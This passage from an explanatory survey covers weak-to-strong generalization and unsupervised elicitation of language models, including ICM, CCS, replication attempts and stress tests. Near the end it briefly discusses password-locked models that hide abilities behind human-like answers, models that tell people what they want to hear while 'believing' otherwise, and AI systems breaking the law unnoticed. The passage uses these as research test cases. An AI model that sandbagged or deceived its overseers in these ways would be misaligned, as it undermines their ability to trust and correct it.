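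$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here CE is the usual prediction loss, $f$ is the student's probability, $w$ is the teacher's label, and $\hat f$ is the student's own answer rounded to yes or no. A larger $\alpha$ penalizes the student less for disagreeing with the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did not help everywhere, and it assumes that the student's confident answers are usually right.

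Later work has clarified when weak labels can draw out a strong model's abilities. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model of training, that they can draw out a feature the strong model already has while preserving what it knows about other tasks. In the experiments in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 weak labels memorised them and did about as well as its teacher on new examples. With 2,000 labels it outperformed the teacher, and with 20,000 it did so early in training but then got worse. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size, as in the chess results.

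The effect can also disappear when the teacher labels unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this on photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of them. This matters for superhuman skills because people would be judging work unlike anything they had judged before.

Burns and colleagues describe two other ways in which their tests may be too easy. First, the flawed labels came from small models, and a large language model has had little reason to learn how small models go wrong. But it has trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can predict human mistakes very well, so if people supply the flawed labels, it may find it easiest to learn to copy them. Second, the pretraining text probably contained questions and answers much like those in the tests. It would contain no such examples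 of a skill that no person has, so weak labels might be less able to draw that skill out. They partly checked this second problem with an image model that had been pretrained on pictures without any labels. After learning from the labels of AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, the model clearly outperformed AlexNet.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses no teacher. It searches for a set of labels that are coherent according to a base model. The labels then serve as training data or as examples in a prompt.

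Suppose the task is to mark solutions to arithmetic problems as true or false. For a set of examples $D$, where $x_i$ is a solution and $y_i$ its label, the *mutual predictability* is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)$$

To compute each term, a program puts the other examples and their labels in the prompt and records the model's probability for the remaining label. The total is high if the labels seem to follow one rule that the model can recognise. Random labels get a low total because the other labels don't help the model predict the missing one.

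Labelling everything "true" would also make each label easy to predict. To prevent this, the method subtracts a penalty for contradictions. Two solutions that give different answers to the same problem can't both be right, for example. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts the contradictions and $\alpha$, usually 50 at the start, sets the balance.

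Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step. It starts with about eight examples and gives them random labels. At each step it picks an example, which may already have a label, and assigns the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labeled examples. It then repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the best score. It keeps the change if the total score has risen, and if the score has fallen by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and drops slowly. With the published settings, the program would accept a fall of 5 points about 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor starting point, and even starting with eight wrong labels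 lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

Wen and colleagues compared models using ICM's labels with models using labels from other sources. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, and the task in Alpaca is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
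| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Better reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The supplied labels are the true answers except on Alpaca, where each comes from one crowd worker. In the Alpaca test, the correct answer is the majority vote of four people, so ICM's lead there shows that it agrees better with a group of people, not that it is more skilled than they are.

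### Guessing who wrote a blog post

The author-gender task is the closest of these to the original question. The model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to say which is more likely to be the man's. The correct answers come from the bloggers' own reports of their gender, whereas those in the test on Reddit users depended on people's guesses from the text.

Five annotators with long experience of reading and writing got 60% right on 100 test pairs. Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, got 80% right when its prompt included examples labeled by ICM, about the same as with the true labels. Wen and colleagues also had the annotators label 48 pairs for use as examples, and the model did worse with those examples.

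This is good evidence that a base model can do better than ordinary readers at a task nobody trained it for. However, the model was compared with people who had no special training, and possibly with single annotators. Their score of 53.8% on the 48 pairs must average individual answers, because a majority vote on each pair could not produce that figure. A pooled group or a specialist in writing style might do better than 60%. Labels that are 53.8% right are also nearly random, so the poor result with human examples doesn't show that careful human labels would hold a model back.

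It is also unclear how much of the skill was latent. Wen and colleagues report that the model scored about 65% with no examples in its prompt. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, got about 75% without examples and about 78% with many true examples. They suspect the prompt format explains part of the difference, because the original prompts ended in a space, which makes Llama models more likely to predict a number next. If their figures are right, the model could already outperform the annotators without examples, and elicitation added only a few points.

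Their attempt to repeat the ICM result failed, even though they used the official code with settings that the original researchers confirmed. Label accuracy on the gender task reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. On Alpaca it rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. Stopping at the peak would have given better results, but someone without the true labels wouldn't know where the peak was.

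### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model. They used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to finetune an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did about as well as one whose reward model had learned from high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code.

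Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, scored the replies. If that model's training relied on human judgements, it might not give a higher score to a reply that was better in ways people can't recognise. The experiment therefore shows that developers can replace many human labels, but it can't show that the assistant improved in such ways.

The reward model trained on ICM's labels slightly outperformed the one trained on 5,000 human labels with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did worse on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to do better than human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks. That is possible, but of these two models, ICM's labels compared less well with human labels on the stronger one.

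### What the search actually finds

The score does not measure truth, so ICM can find only a distinction that is already natural to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to predict this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

The method can also settle on the wrong distinction. In the discussion of the forum post *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, one reader described running it on moral dilemmas. The labels separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty, which is a coherent division but not the same as right and wrong.

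*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, from Google DeepMind, had already found this problem in an older method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS searches for a probe that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. True answers meet that condition, but so can answers unrelated to truth. Suppose a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions a banana, and reverses them otherwise. Its answers are perfectly confident and opposite, so CCS scores it as highly as an equally confident probe that gives the true answers. In the experiments, unsupervised methods tended to find whatever feature was most prominent in the activations.

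Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability deals with this. Shrivastava and colleagues tested that claim by trying methods that leave mutual predictability out. The simplest put examples with random labels in the prompt, which closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Another fed the model's answers back as examples for the next round and removed contradictions, which closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Feeding answers back may indirectly favour predictable labels, so the result doesn't prove that mutual predictability is useless. But a commenter on the original post, who supervised some of the follow-up work, added a note expressing more doubt that mutual predictability was essential.

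The follow-up also found that the contradiction check for TruthfulQA leaks information. It treats answers to one question as consistent if they share the same true label, so one obviously false answer can reveal that several others are false. When the training sets for arithmetic and Alpaca grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, finetuning on the supplied labels improved by about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly either didn't improve or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger runs taught the models something new, which elicitation can't do.

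*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior that gives higher probability to sets of answers that fit together well given its training data. Choosing the most coherent set is then like preferring the simplest explanation. The theory also suggests that the methods can fail when most of the training text shares a misconception, because the most coherent answers may express it.

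### Misleading cues and missing examples

Canavan and colleagues built harder tests for several unsupervised methods. They included the method that feeds a model's answers back to it, which takes less compute than ICM, but did not run ICM itself. They also tried *easy-to-hard generalisation*, which trains a model on simple questions with known answers in the hope that what it learns will carry over to difficult ones.

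In one test, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two arithmetic solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation had a much smaller effect, and changing the tense of a solution had almost none. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is a more prominent feature to the model. In another test, the prompts asked whether politicians' statements were true, but the labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

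They also tested how well methods could separate safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as would be normal in practice. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only easy-to-hard generalisation exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The methods were also overconfident: on a mixture of arithmetic and political opinions, they were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the arithmetic.

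Combining methods helped in some cases but not reliably. In later forum comments, Wen wrote that unsupervised and weakly supervised elicitation could still scale to superhuman tasks. He distinguished this from the problem of helping people supervise models. He also suggested training models on superhuman tasks that have objective answers, such as predicting research results.

### Knowing whether it worked

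Researchers could check the gender test because the bloggers had stated their gender. For a skill that nobody can judge, they would have no true labels, so they could not calculate the ceiling score that PGR requires. They could measure how much a model's answers differed from its teacher's, but not whether they were more accurate.

Tests on easier questions can't show whether a model follows a rule of giving the true answer or a rule of giving the answer that a careful expert would give. The two rules agree on every question that experts get right, so a model could score 100% on thousands of such questions while following either one. They differ only where experts are wrong, and we don't have known answers to those questions. Testing for coherence doesn't distinguish the rules either, because expert opinion is fairly coherent. A commenter on the ICM post said that ICM's value would depend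 on cases like this, where a model can predict very well what people want to hear but "believes" something else.

Researchers can partly test a method by using supervision from non-experts and having experts grade the results. This can show that the method overcomes the non-experts' mistakes, but the pretraining text probably contains the experts' views, so the model may just have learned to predict them. Password-locked models allow another partial test, because researchers know which ability they hid. They could hide a strong ability behind convincing human-like answers and check whether a method recovers the ability or only those answers, though abilities hidden this way may be unusually easy to find.

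Outcomes that arrive after the model has answered are the best evidence where they exist. If experts predict 60% of experimental results correctly and a model predicts 65%, it takes about 400 results for the difference to be twice the standard error of the model's score. That would show that the model predicts better than the experts, but not that it had done its best. A different method might have brought the same network to 80%, and no one would know until some method scored higher.

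A contributor to the discussion of the follow-up by Shrivastava and colleagues proposed that if a technique solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones that other people built, it would be worth using where a 90% solution helps. This standard would be a reasonable basis for trying a method, but it relies on the tests resembling the real task. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test it directly on those cases, and its failures could go unnoticed until one caused serious harm.
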